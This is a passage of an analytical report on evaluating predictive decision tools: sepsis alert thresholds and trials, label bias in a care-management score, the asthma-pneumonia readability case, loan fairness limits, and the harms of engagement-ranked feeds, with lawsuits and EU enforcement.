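The value of p depends on what staff do in response to an alert. A nurse's visit to the bedside takes a few minutes and might be worthwhile at a risk of 2 percent. In that case, based on the 2021 figures, it is better to visit everyone if there are enough nurses. Strong antibiotics have side effects and encourage resistant bacteria, so a doctor might want a risk of 20 percent before giving them to a patient who is otherwise stable. At that threshold, no patient should receive them because of the alert alone. The alert is most useful for actions with a threshold between these two, such as an extra blood test. Epic's point about different users is sound in this respect, since a rapid response team and a ward doctor may have different values of p.

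The formula also counts every sepsis case with an alert as a full benefit, as if the patient would otherwise have gone untreated. In the 2021 data, 660 of the 843 patients had received timely antibiotics anyway. If the alert helped only the other 183, it would be better than no alert only for p below 183/(183 + 6,128), or 2.9 percent. Even that figure is generous, because it assumes that staff would have acted on all 183 alerts soon enough to help. A full comparison with screening everyone would need the same correction for patients already in treatment, since that policy would also reach many of them.

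The number of sepsis cases depends on the definition used. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same encounters and found 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under a definition for public health surveillance and 2,366 under the one Medicare uses to judge hospitals. With fewer cases, a smaller share of the alerts is correct, which lowers the upper limit on p. A hospital could therefore make the same alerts look worthwhile or wasteful by changing the definition.

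### Alert fatigue and changes in behaviour

Net benefit gives every false alarm the same weight. In practice, alert fatigue may make the thirtieth false alarm of a shift more damaging than the first. If staff ignored a random half of all alerts, the net benefit at p = 8 percent would fall from 8.1 to 4.0 per 1,000, and the upper limit of 12.1 percent would not change. The greater danger is that staff also start to ignore other alarms, or that false alarms take time from patients who need it. Analysts can subtract these harms from the net benefit once someone has measured them.

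Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that alerts would need to be correct about 60 percent of the time to strike a reasonable balance. No published setting of Epic's model comes close to that rate. In the Mass General Brigham data, the share of correct alerts never exceeded 50 percent, even at scores that few patients reached.

Many hospitals mute an alert for several hours after it first appears. Wong and colleagues found that an eight-hour pause greatly reduced the number of alerts, but the remaining ones were no more accurate. Tuttle and colleagues found that the pause also lowered the hourly AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53. They believe that early false alarms mute later warnings for patients who go on to develop sepsis. Some of the drop may come from the counting method, if a patient whose alert appeared two hours earlier counts as missed while the alert is muted.

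The absence of an alert can also change behaviour, because a doctor who trusts the system may take it as reassurance. In the 2021 data, 1,709 patients had sepsis without an alert. If false reassurance delayed treatment for 11 percent of them, it would affect as many patients as the 183 whom the alert might have helped. Net benefit counts a missed case as no worse than having no alert system, so it does not measure this harm.

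### Silent trials and randomized trials

In a silent trial, the model runs on live patient data but staff don't see its output. Dutta and colleagues ran one before their hospitals decided whether to use the model. A silent trial shows whether the inputs arrive in time and in the right format, how many alerts staff would receive, and which threshold suits the local patients. It also prevents the alerts from influencing the outcomes they predict. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, but their hospitals already depended on sepsis alerts.

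A silent trial can't show whether alerts help patients, because nobody responds to them. A 2023 study by Cull and colleagues compared results before and after version 1's alerts were turned on, and found 44 percent lower odds of dying in hospital with sepsis. Dutta and colleagues point out that the study relied on billing codes, and that staff who pay more attention to sepsis also diagnose more mild cases. If a hospital has 15 deaths among 100 sepsis cases, then adds 50 mild cases with 1 death, its sepsis mortality falls from 15 to 10.7 percent without any lives being saved.

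A randomized trial avoids this problem by showing the alerts for a randomly chosen group of patients and hiding them for the rest. The two groups are alike on average in everything except the alerts, so the comparison includes the effects of fatigue, reassurance and unnecessary treatment as well as earlier detection. The researchers still have to count outcomes among all patients, or among those who qualified before any alert appeared, because alerts can change who gets a diagnosis. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) ran a randomized project with sepsis alerts for doctors and pharmacists in an emergency department, and reported faster antibiotics. This is encouraging, but if doctors treat on false alarms, more people without sepsis will also get antibiotics.

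Showing an effect on deaths takes a far larger trial. If 10 percent of patients with sepsis die and the alert reduces this to 9 percent, a trial with the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference needs about 27,000 patients with sepsis, more than three times as many as in the four health systems Wong and colleagues studied. At the rate of sepsis in those systems, finding that many patients would take over 800,000 encounters. Several hospital systems could run such a trial together, but a single hospital could not.

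### What a hospital should check for itself

Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to validate version 2 on their own patients, mute repeated alerts and plan how staff will sort true alarms from false ones. Epic told the reporter Vaidya in 2026 that it also advises its customers to validate and customize the tool locally. Yet health systems commonly introduce such tools without validating them internally, according to research Wong and colleagues cite.

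Local retraining makes this check more important. Once Emory and MetroHealth have each tuned version 2 to their own records, they are using different models, so a good result at one is more evidence about Epic's training method than about the other hospital's model. FDA clearance, for tools that have it, also doesn't establish how well a locally tuned model works. The hospital should test its tuned model on data from a later period than the training data. Dutta and colleagues trained theirs on patients from early 2023 and tested it on patients from March to August 2024. They also calculated its accuracy week by week and found no decline. A hospital can continue this weekly check after the alerts go live.

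In a useful local test, the hospital would decide in advance what staff will do after an alert, and so what value of p is reasonable. It would then count only predictions made before clinicians act, include repeated alerts, and report results separately for the emergency department, the wards and intensive care. In the Mass General Brigham data, the AUROC for sepsis within eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department but 0.76 in intensive care, so one threshold is unlikely to suit both.

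Small hospitals will struggle to measure the alert's sensitivity alone. With 100 sepsis cases, an estimated sensitivity of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points either way. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study had 102 cases between them in five and a half months. A hospital of that size would need about a year of silent running to reach even this precision, or would need to pool its results with similar hospitals that use the same version of the model and the same threshold.

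## Scores that allocate medical care and loans

A sepsis alert predicts the condition the hospital wants to treat, so a careful test can show whether it works. For many other decision-support tools, developers choose a label that is easier to measure than the outcome that matters to people. The label is the recorded outcome that training treats as the correct answer. If the two outcomes differ, a model can pass every accuracy test and still direct help to the wrong patients.

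### A score that predicted spending

American health systems run high-risk care management programmes, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so the systems use algorithms to choose patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), published in *Science*, examined one of the most widely used of these algorithms. The team had its inputs, its scores and the patients' later health records, which outsiders can rarely get. Stoyanovich and Wood reprint the full study in *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader.

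The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white insured patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider it for patients above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Laboratory tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern. Black patients also had more severe diabetes than white patients with equal scores, and earlier research links a difference of that size to a 30 percent difference in mortality.

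The algorithm used one year's insurance claims, but not race, to predict a patient's total medical spending the next year. It predicted spending well for both Black and white patients. Among patients with the top 5 percent of scores, spending averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. An auditor who checked only whether patients with equal scores had equal spending would have found little wrong.

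The bias arose because spending depends on access to care as well as illness. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. They had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest causes including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and doctors' attitudes.

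An example with invented numbers shows how an accurate prediction produces the gap. Suppose each chronic condition adds $6,000 a year to a white patient's spending and $4,800 to a Black patient's. A perfect predictor of spending gives the same score, $24,000, to a white patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five.

The gap would remain even if the model had zero expected error or more data of the same kind. The model would also pass external validation against spending wherever the same inequality exists. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that spending would have passed a conventional validity check as a label because it is reliable and well measured.

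The manufacturer had a reason to predict total spending, since these programmes are partly meant to save money. But they save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care. Total spending is therefore an imperfect target even for an insurer that cares only about its own costs.

### What a different label changes

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three models in the same way on different labels, again without race as an input. They then looked at the 3 percent of patients to whom each model gave the highest scores:

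| Label | Share of all spending | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total spending | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable spending (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the selected group. It had a proportionally much smaller effect on how much spending and illness the group accounted for.

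In the study's best-known result, a simulation raised the share of Black patients above the 97th percentile from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. It replaced white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. The simulation used the conditions patients turned out to have, which are not known at the time of prediction, so the 26.7 percent is a better guide to what a new label could achieve.

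Doctors made the final decision on many enrolments, but they corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those enrolled, and would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

A count of chronic conditions can understate illness in people who see doctors less often, because a condition enters the record only after a diagnosis. The count also does not measure how much a patient would benefit from the programme, and the sickest patients may not benefit most. To find out who does, a health system would have to compare similar patients with and without the extra care.

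### Efforts to correct such scores

After the study, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer and the researchers then changed the label to an index that combined health with spending, keeping the inputs and training method the same. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. They hoped to include the improvement in a later version of the product, but it is unconfirmed whether hospitals received it.

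The study did not name the product. KFF Health News' *Racial Bias In Hospitals* (2019) identified its source as Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. According to the civil liberties group NYCLU, New York officials asked UnitedHealth to investigate and show that the algorithm, Impact Pro, was not racially discriminatory. Milliman, which sells another risk score, began using Medicare records to check its own models for the same bias. A federal rule adopted in 2024 required health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to reduce discrimination by such tools.

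*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* presents AEquity, a method for catching a bad label early. It compared the three candidate labels using only 1,024 patient records, half from each group. With a sample this small, a developer can run the comparison before building the full model, but still has to think of a better label to compare.

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the case to study which inputs a model should use. More information normally improves a prediction, but it can lead to worse decisions when the label is biased. Suppose that people who live far from a clinic spend less on care but are no healthier. Adding distance to the model would improve its prediction of spending but worsen its ranking of patients by need.

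An audit, *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), compared a model trained on spending with one trained on chronic conditions, after converting both sets of predictions into numbers of conditions. Training on conditions reduced the racial gap by 0.47 conditions, in a population that averaged 1.35. The audit also found that the spending model overestimated women's conditions by 0.73 more than men's, which a check of race alone would have missed. The model trained on conditions showed no such gap between women and men.

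### Asthma patients rated as low risk

A label can measure exactly what the deployer cares about and still mislead if past decisions affected it. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe an American project from the mid-1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. On one of the project's two data sets, neural networks reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

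Another team member was testing a method that produced readable rules. According to one rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. The pattern was real because doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous and usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that their death rate was below average. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* adds that people with asthma probably notice breathing trouble sooner and reach a doctor earlier.

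If the hospital had used the rule to decide whom to admit, it would have sent asthma patients home without the care that had kept them alive. The model estimates the risk of death given the treatment patients received in the past, but the doctor needs to know the risk if the patient stays at home. Testing the model on held-back records from the same hospitals would not reveal the difference, because asthma patients in those records received intensive care too.

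Whether the model is wrong depends on its use. In the talk slides *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), the same pattern is correct for a health insurer, which wants to forecast deaths under existing care. A safety case for the insurer would therefore be no evidence that a hospital could safely use the model to choose treatment.

### Whether readable models are inherently safer

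The project team knew several ways to fix the asthma problem but rejected the neural networks because they worried about similar patterns that nobody could see. For example, pregnant women might also receive prompt treatment and so appear to be at low risk. The team chose logistic regression, which had learned the same asthma pattern but let them correct it by changing one number.

Varshney and Alemzadeh cite this work in support of their claim that readable models are a form of inherently safe design. Caruana and colleagues strengthened the claim by showing that a readable model need not be less accurate. Their model adds up separate contributions from each input and from selected pairs of inputs:

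log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here p is the probability of death, β₀ is a constant, and each f is a curve or coloured grid a doctor can look at. The curve for age is flat up to 50 and rises steeply after 66. On 14,199 patients with 46 inputs each, this model had an AUROC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which are less readable.

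In the curves, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death, probably because these patients, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. Finding these patterns is good evidence for readability, but it also shows readability's main weakness, which is that people can overlook problems in a model they can read. The original project had used readable models too, and people noticed the asthma rule but missed these two similar patterns for about twenty years.

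Readability is also of limited use when the fault is in the label. A fully readable version of the care-management score would have shown, correctly and unsurprisingly, that high spending in one year predicts high spending in the next, and its formula would not have included race. *Beyond Model Interpretability* (2024) uses this case to argue that people need to understand the social conditions behind the data as well as the model's workings. The label is the easiest part of a model to read, as a defender of readable models could fairly point out, but the developers knew they were predicting spending and thought it a sensible choice.

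Reading a model also doesn't reveal the correct value for a faulty term. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the terms in a patient's score add up to −2.2, including −0.5 for asthma, which gives a predicted risk of death of 10 percent. Deleting the asthma term raises the risk to 15 percent, and changing the term to +0.5 raises it to 23 percent. A hospital that admits patients whose risk is above 20 percent would send this patient home after the first correction but admit them after the second. The correct value can't be estimated from the records because they contain too few asthma patients who went without intensive care.

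If developers try to fix the model by removing asthma from the inputs and retraining, the model may learn part of the same pattern from correlated inputs such as wheezing. Developers can more safely delete or edit the asthma term after training and leave the other terms unchanged.

In practice, size limits how much of a model people can inspect. The same researchers built a model of hospital readmissions with 3,956 inputs and more than 4,000 terms. Nobody can study that many curves carefully, so they illustrated the model with the six most important terms for each of three patients.

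A tester can effectively check any opaque model for a suspected fault, for example by changing "asthma" from no to yes and seeing whether the predicted risk falls. A readable model can also reveal faults nobody suspected, provided that someone with medical knowledge goes through the terms one by one. A safety case that relies on readability should therefore state who read the model, what they questioned and what they changed.

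### Whose costs count in a loan decision

Most people would agree on what counts as a bad outcome in the medical examples, but not in a lending case that Varshney and Alemzadeh worked on. The task was to decide which of the rural poor in India should receive loans for solar panels, based on their application forms. In their description, the applicant wants the loan whatever the chance of repayment, the lender wants to approve only people likely to repay, and society wants the system to treat groups such as religions and genders fairly.

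The costs below are invented, but they follow this description:

| Result | Cost to applicant | Cost to lender | Cost to society in unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved, repays | 0 | 0 | none |
| Approved, defaults | 0 | 10 | none |
| Refused, would have repaid | 5 | 1 | high if it happens more often in one group |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 5 | 0 | disputed |

With these costs, the lender should approve an applicant if the probability of default, p, satisfies 10p < 1 − p, or p below 1/11 (about 9 percent). A model that minimizes the applicant's costs would approve everyone. Both models could use the same data and the same accurate estimates of p.

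The zero for an applicant who defaults is doubtful, because a poor family that cannot repay may lose the panel and still owe money. Easy approval can therefore hurt the people it is meant to help. People dispute the last row because they define fairness differently. Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, in an essay that Stoyanovich and Wood also reprint, distinguish demographic parity, which compares approval rates across whole groups, from equality of opportunity, which compares them only among people who would repay. They add that discrimination elsewhere, for example by employers, can make people less able to repay.

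Unfairness also differs from the other losses because it depends on how the lender treats other applicants, so nobody can calculate it from one application. It therefore does not fit easily into a loss function that adds up separate cases.

In that part of India, an applicant's surname is a strong sign of religion and caste. Including it improved the model's accuracy by a couple of percentage points but made the results less fair. Dropping it is not a complete solution, because other inputs may carry the same information. An applicant's village or occupation, for instance, might reveal caste. A developer can check for this by trying to predict the religious or caste group indicated by the surname from the remaining inputs. To allow this check, the lender has to keep the surname on record even if the model never uses it.

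### A limit on the ratio of harm

Varshney and Alemzadeh propose treating fairness as a safety factor. The expected harm to a protected group should be at most 5/4 of the expected harm to everyone else:

E[L | protected group] / E[L | other applicants] ≤ 5/4

The number is adapted from the American "80 percent rule" for employment, under which each group's acceptance rate should be at least 80 percent of the highest group's. If 25 percent of female applicants receive job offers, at least 20 percent of male applicants should too.

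The two rules can give opposite results. Suppose a lender approves 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of another. The ratio of approval rates is 0.89, which satisfies the 80 percent rule. But the refusal rates are 10 and 20 percent, so if every refusal does equal harm, the ratio of harm is 2, which exceeds the other rule's limit of 5/4.

The paper's formula also needs a correction, because it compares each group's total contribution to harm rather than the harm per person. A small group would almost always pass, however badly the lender treated its members. The version above divides by group size, which matches the paper's description in words.

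Suppose 800 applicants belong to the majority and 200 to a protected group, and count one unit of harm whenever the lender refuses someone who would have repaid. The lender wrongly refuses 80 people in the majority, or 0.10 per person, and 40 in the protected group, or 0.20 per person. The ratio is 2. The lender could meet the limit in either of two ways:

| Policy | Wrongly refused, majority | Wrongly refused, protected | Ratio per person | Total |
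|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 80 | 40 | 2.00 | 120 |
| Approve more of the protected group | 80 | 25 | 1.25 | 105 |
| Refuse more of the majority | 128 | 40 | 1.25 | 168 |

The last policy meets the limit only by refusing 48 more people who would have repaid, without helping anyone in the protected group, which philosophers call levelling down.

A lender could arrive at this policy without ill will. If approving 15 more good borrowers in the protected group means also accepting 5 who will default, then at the lender's costs it loses 50 and gains 15, for a net cost of 35. Refusing 48 good borrowers in the majority costs 48, but if this also screens out 3 defaulters, it saves 30, for a net cost of 18. Software that minimizes the lender's costs under the 5/4 limit would therefore level down.

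An added rule could prevent this, for example that no group may end up with more harm per person than it has now. The lender could also minimize harm to the worst-off group, which gives it no reason to hurt the better-off group. Better information about protected applicants, such as rent or phone payment records, might reduce wrong refusals without adding defaults. The 5/4 limit on its own is useful for flagging a possible problem, but it is a poor objective for the lender to optimize.

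Small groups add uncertainty. Even if the lender could count 25 wrong refusals among 200 people, the 95 percent interval for the underlying count would run from about 16 to 37. The ratio of the group's rate to the majority's could then be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.8, with the majority's rate known exactly.

### Applicants whose repayment nobody observes

In practice, the lender can't count wrong refusals, because it never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a recorded outcome. Suppose the lender in the example refused 120 majority applicants and 60 protected ones. It knows only that it wrongly refused between 0 and 120 majority applicants and between 0 and 60 protected ones. These ranges allow any ratio of harm, so the lender cannot show that it meets the 5/4 limit without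 further assumptions or data.

Selective labels also distort training. Suppose loan officers approved landless applicants only when a neighbour vouched for them, but never recorded the vouching, and nearly all of those borrowers repaid. A model trained on the records would rate landless applicants as safe and approve others nobody had vouched for. The asthma rule arose similarly, from an unrecorded difference in how people had handled asthma cases. A lender can also overestimate a group's risk, and if it has always refused that group, it has no repayment records that could correct the mistake.

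One remedy is for the lender to approve a random few of the applicants it would normally refuse. If it lends to 30 of the 180 and 10 default, the estimated default rate is 33 percent, with a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. At the lender's costs, the 10 defaults lose 100 and the 20 good loans offset 20 of that, for a net cost of 80. The experiment could also leave 10 poor families in debt, so smaller loans or gentler terms would be appropriate, although either might change how people repay. Hospitals have less freedom to run such tests because, as Caruana and colleagues point out, it is usually unethical to change or randomize patients' care to get unbiased data.

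A lender whose loan officers differ in strictness can sometimes estimate how many of the applicants refused by the stricter ones would have repaid. Suppose it assigns applications to two officers at random. The stricter officer approves 80 of every 100 applicants, and 4 percent of those borrowers default, which is 3.2 people. The more lenient officer approves 90, and 6 percent default, which is 5.4 people. If both officers rank applicants in roughly the same order, the 10 extra approvals produced 2.2 defaults, so about 78 percent of the applicants whom only the stricter officer refuses would repay. The comparison provides no information about the 10 applicants in every 100 whom both officers refuse.

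## Recommendation feeds and chat assistants as sources of harm

A company that runs a feed can record what almost every user clicks, whereas a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. In their 2017 paper, Varshney and Alemzadeh are confident in data products partly because this feedback is so abundant. They argue that billions of clicks and large A/B tests leave little uncertainty for safety strategies to reduce. They accept that a biased advertising system might show someone a lower-paying job instead of a better-paid one, and that this person might end up with a worse life. But they decline to treat "such a delayed and only hypothetical consequence" as a safety issue.

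An A/B test is a randomized experiment on a live product. The company gives the current version to one random group of users and a new version to another, then compares what the two groups do.

The paper lists media recommendation among its data products, but its argument relies only on advertisements and spam filters. Feeds used by children are a harder test of the claim, as are chat assistants, which reached a mass audience only after 2022.

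### Advertisements and spam

The claim about knowledge is largely right for ranking advertisements. Suppose 1 percent of users click on an advertisement, and a company tries a new ranking method on 10 million people while another 10 million keep the old one. If the new method raises the click rate to 1.01 percent, the groups produce about 101,000 and 100,000 clicks, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 40. The test is sensitive because clicks are frequent and immediate, and the company records every one. Spam filters are similar, because users move good messages out of the junk folder within days and most mistakes do them little harm.

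The claim about cost is weaker, even for advertising. The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam ads under digital rules* reported the European Commission's preliminary finding that millions of deceptive advertisements on Facebook and Instagram had generated billions of impressions in the EU. Some used AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures and promote investments. These typically led to fraudulent sites that asked for payment details. Someone can lose their savings this way in an afternoon, and an A/B test that counts clicks would record the victim's click as a success.

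### Engagement as an objective

Companies rank feeds largely by predicted engagement, which means the chance that a user will click, like, reply or keep watching. In 2023 Twitter, now X, published weights from its ranking system. A post's score was a weighted sum of the probabilities of different actions:

score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + …

The ranking formula gave a like a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 13.5. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1 percent chance of replying to it. The photo scores 0.05 + 0.0135, or about 0.064. An insulting political post with a 2 percent chance of a like and a 1 percent chance of an angry reply scores 0.01 + 0.135 = 0.145, so it ranks above the photo. The formula also subtracted points if the user was likely to ask for less of such content, but most people who dislike a post scroll past it.

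Engagement is used as a label, as medical spending was in the care-management score. It is easy to record and often related to what people want, but a model can predict it perfectly and still rank posts badly. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model this problem in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022). Users in their model have both impulses and considered preferences, and may spend more time on a site either because the content got better or because they found it harder to stop. Usage data alone may not be enough to tell which happened.

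Two economic experiments suggest that the difference is large. Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song paid people to cut their phone use and let them limit their own app use. In *Digital Addiction* (2022), they estimated that self-control problems account for 31 percent of participants' social media time. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues asked American students how much they would need to be paid to leave TikTok for four weeks. The average was $59 if they left alone, but the students would have paid $28 for everyone at their university, including themselves, to leave. They stayed partly because everyone else was there, so their continued use is poor evidence that TikTok improved their lives.

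A feed can also harm someone through a series of videos that are each harmless alone. UNN's *The EU has brought serious accusations against TikTok* reports EU officials' account of a user who presses "not interested" on a video about eating habits and is still offered videos about diets and body image. Every video is legal. A loss function that scores each video separately and sums the scores would give forty of them a total harm of zero, even if together they worsen an eating disorder.

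### Experiments on feed ranking

Andrew Guess and colleagues worked with Meta on one of the largest experiments on feed ranking, published in *Science* in 2023. For three months around the 2020 American election, they gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of the usual ranked one. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook, they saw less uncivil content but more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Their political attitudes did not measurably change. Other researchers later pointed out that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the standard feed may have contained less of it than usual.

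Smitha Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's ranking with a time-ordered feed in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025). Of the political posts the algorithm chose, 62 percent expressed anger, compared with 52 percent in the time-ordered feed. Users did not prefer the algorithm's political selection and said it made them feel worse about the other political side. When the researchers ranked posts by users' stated preferences, hostile content declined, but users may also have seen fewer views they disagreed with.

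Researchers can now run such tests without the platform's help. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) wrote a browser extension that reordered the X feeds of 1,256 volunteers for ten days during the 2024 election campaign. Showing people less content that expressed hostility to the other party, or support for undemocratic acts, made their feelings towards that party about two points warmer on a 100-point scale, while showing them more made their feelings colder by a similar amount.

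These experiments are good evidence that ranking affects what people see, and some evidence that it affects how they feel within days. But the participants were adults and the main outcomes were political, so the experiments provide no estimate of how a feed affects depression in a 13-year-old.

### The dispute over mental health

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues in *The Anxious Generation* (2024) that smartphones and social media are a major cause of the rise in adolescent depression since the early 2010s. The best evidence for this claim comes from comparisons that don't depend on who chooses to use social media. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and Braghieri, Levy and Makarin found in *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022) that students' mental health worsened after it arrived.

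Candice Odgers, a psychologist who studies adolescents, argued in *Nature* (2024) that most studies show only correlations, and that young people who already have problems may turn to social media more. The correlations are also small. In data on more than 350,000 adolescents, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. A committee of the US National Academies concluded in 2023 that the research did not show that social media changes adolescent health across the population.

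A feed can seriously harm a few people even if its average effect is small. If it made 2 users in 100 worse by a full standard deviation and left the others unaffected, the average change would be 0.02 standard deviations, which most surveys could not distinguish from zero. A small effect can also matter when it is spread equally over everyone. Allcott and colleagues (2025) paid some Facebook and Instagram users to deactivate their accounts for six weeks before the 2020 election. Their emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.04 for Instagram. If 15 percent of people are above the threshold for depression on a bell-shaped scale, an improvement of 0.06 standard deviations for everyone would bring about 14 people in every thousand below it. The real change may be less uniform, and the participants were again adults.

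Haidt's critics have a strong case that nobody has shown feeds to be the main cause of a generation's distress. Safety assessors don't need to settle that question, but they do need to estimate how often a particular design seriously harms its users. A survey average is nearly useless for that estimate, whichever side is right.

The companies could have learned more than outsiders. Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to US court filings, Meta ended a study after finding that people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta said the method was flawed. It may have been, since participants who know they have quit may expect to feel better. But A/B tests and similar experiments can reduce uncertainty about harm only if the company measures the harm, and the company must publish the results for outsiders to rely on them.

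### Court cases over platform design

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first lawsuit of its kind to reach trial. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old known as KGM, started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11, according to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026). She testified that she had become addicted as a child, Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). The companies replied that nobody can blame their services for complex mental health problems.

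In the United States, Section 230 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post, which has made such cases difficult. KGM's lawyers therefore argued that the design itself was defective. *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (Michigan Public, 2026) lists the features they attacked: infinite scroll, constant notifications, autoplay and beauty filters. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and punitive damages of $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube (Law360, *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube*, 2026). In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*, 2026), and Meta appealed in July (Associated Press, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026).

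The verdict counts against the word "hypothetical" in the 2017 paper, since a jury heard the evidence and held two companies responsible for an actual injury. It is weak evidence about how common such injuries are, because the case concerned one person and a civil jury needs only to find a claim more likely true than false. Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Found Liable in First Social Media Addiction Trial* (2026) took the nine days of deliberation as a sign of how hard it is to say how much of a young person's distress is due to social media. The word "delayed" fits the case well, since the verdict came 14 years after KGM first used YouTube. The delay did not make the injury milder, but it meant that an A/B test lasting a few weeks could not detect it.

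Later cases have led to large settlements but little public evidence. In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every American state and territory over harm to teenagers and agreed to change Instagram and Facebook for them. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) puts the payment at more than $18 billion, while DPA's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content* gives nearly $16.7 billion. According to *Snapchat settles with two teens during trial* (2026), $5 billion of the payment depends on the states reaching similar deals with Snap, TikTok and YouTube. All four companies also settled with the two teenagers whose claims were due for trial in Los Angeles that autumn. The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026) notes that the companies still deny designing their platforms to addict young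 people. When a case settles, executives do not have to testify and internal documents stay out of public view, so researchers lose material that would help them estimate the harm.

### Risk assessments and audits under the Digital Services Act

American courts mostly act after someone claims an injury, whereas the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest platforms to look for harm in advance. The DSA's strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

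These companies must assess their systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching any function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include illegal content, damage to fundamental rights and elections, and serious effects on public health, minors or people's physical and mental well-being. The assessment must cover the design of the recommendation system. The companies must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. They must also offer at least one version of each recommendation system that does not rely on profiling the user.

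Each year the company pays an independent auditor to check its compliance. The auditor must not have provided the company with certain other services in the previous 12 months and cannot audit it for more than ten years in a row. The auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments, or a negative one. The company has a month to respond to any recommendations and must give reasons for not following any of them. It later publishes the risk assessment and the audit, but may remove confidential information.

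The process resembles a safety case with an outside assessor, except that the DSA sets no numerical limit on harm. An auditor can check that a company considered eating disorders, but has no agreed rate to compare with the company's own. The Commission found evidence that the risk from the scam advertisements stayed largely unchanged despite Meta's first four annual assessments.

The Commission can open its own investigations and impose fines of up to 6 percent of worldwide turnover. In February 2026 it issued its first preliminary finding on addictive design, against TikTok. Negreiro and Anaç (2026) write in *Addictive design on online platforms* that no earlier enforcement action had focused on a platform's harmful architecture rather than on illegal content, data protection or competition. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026)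 states that TikTok's assessment disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. Both indicators are common and quick to measure, so TikTok could have included them in ordinary A/B tests. The Commission also judged TikTok's screen-time tools ineffective because users can easily dismiss them.

The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) made similar accusations against Meta in July. According to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), the Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and to make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented". The article considers the legal basis contestable.

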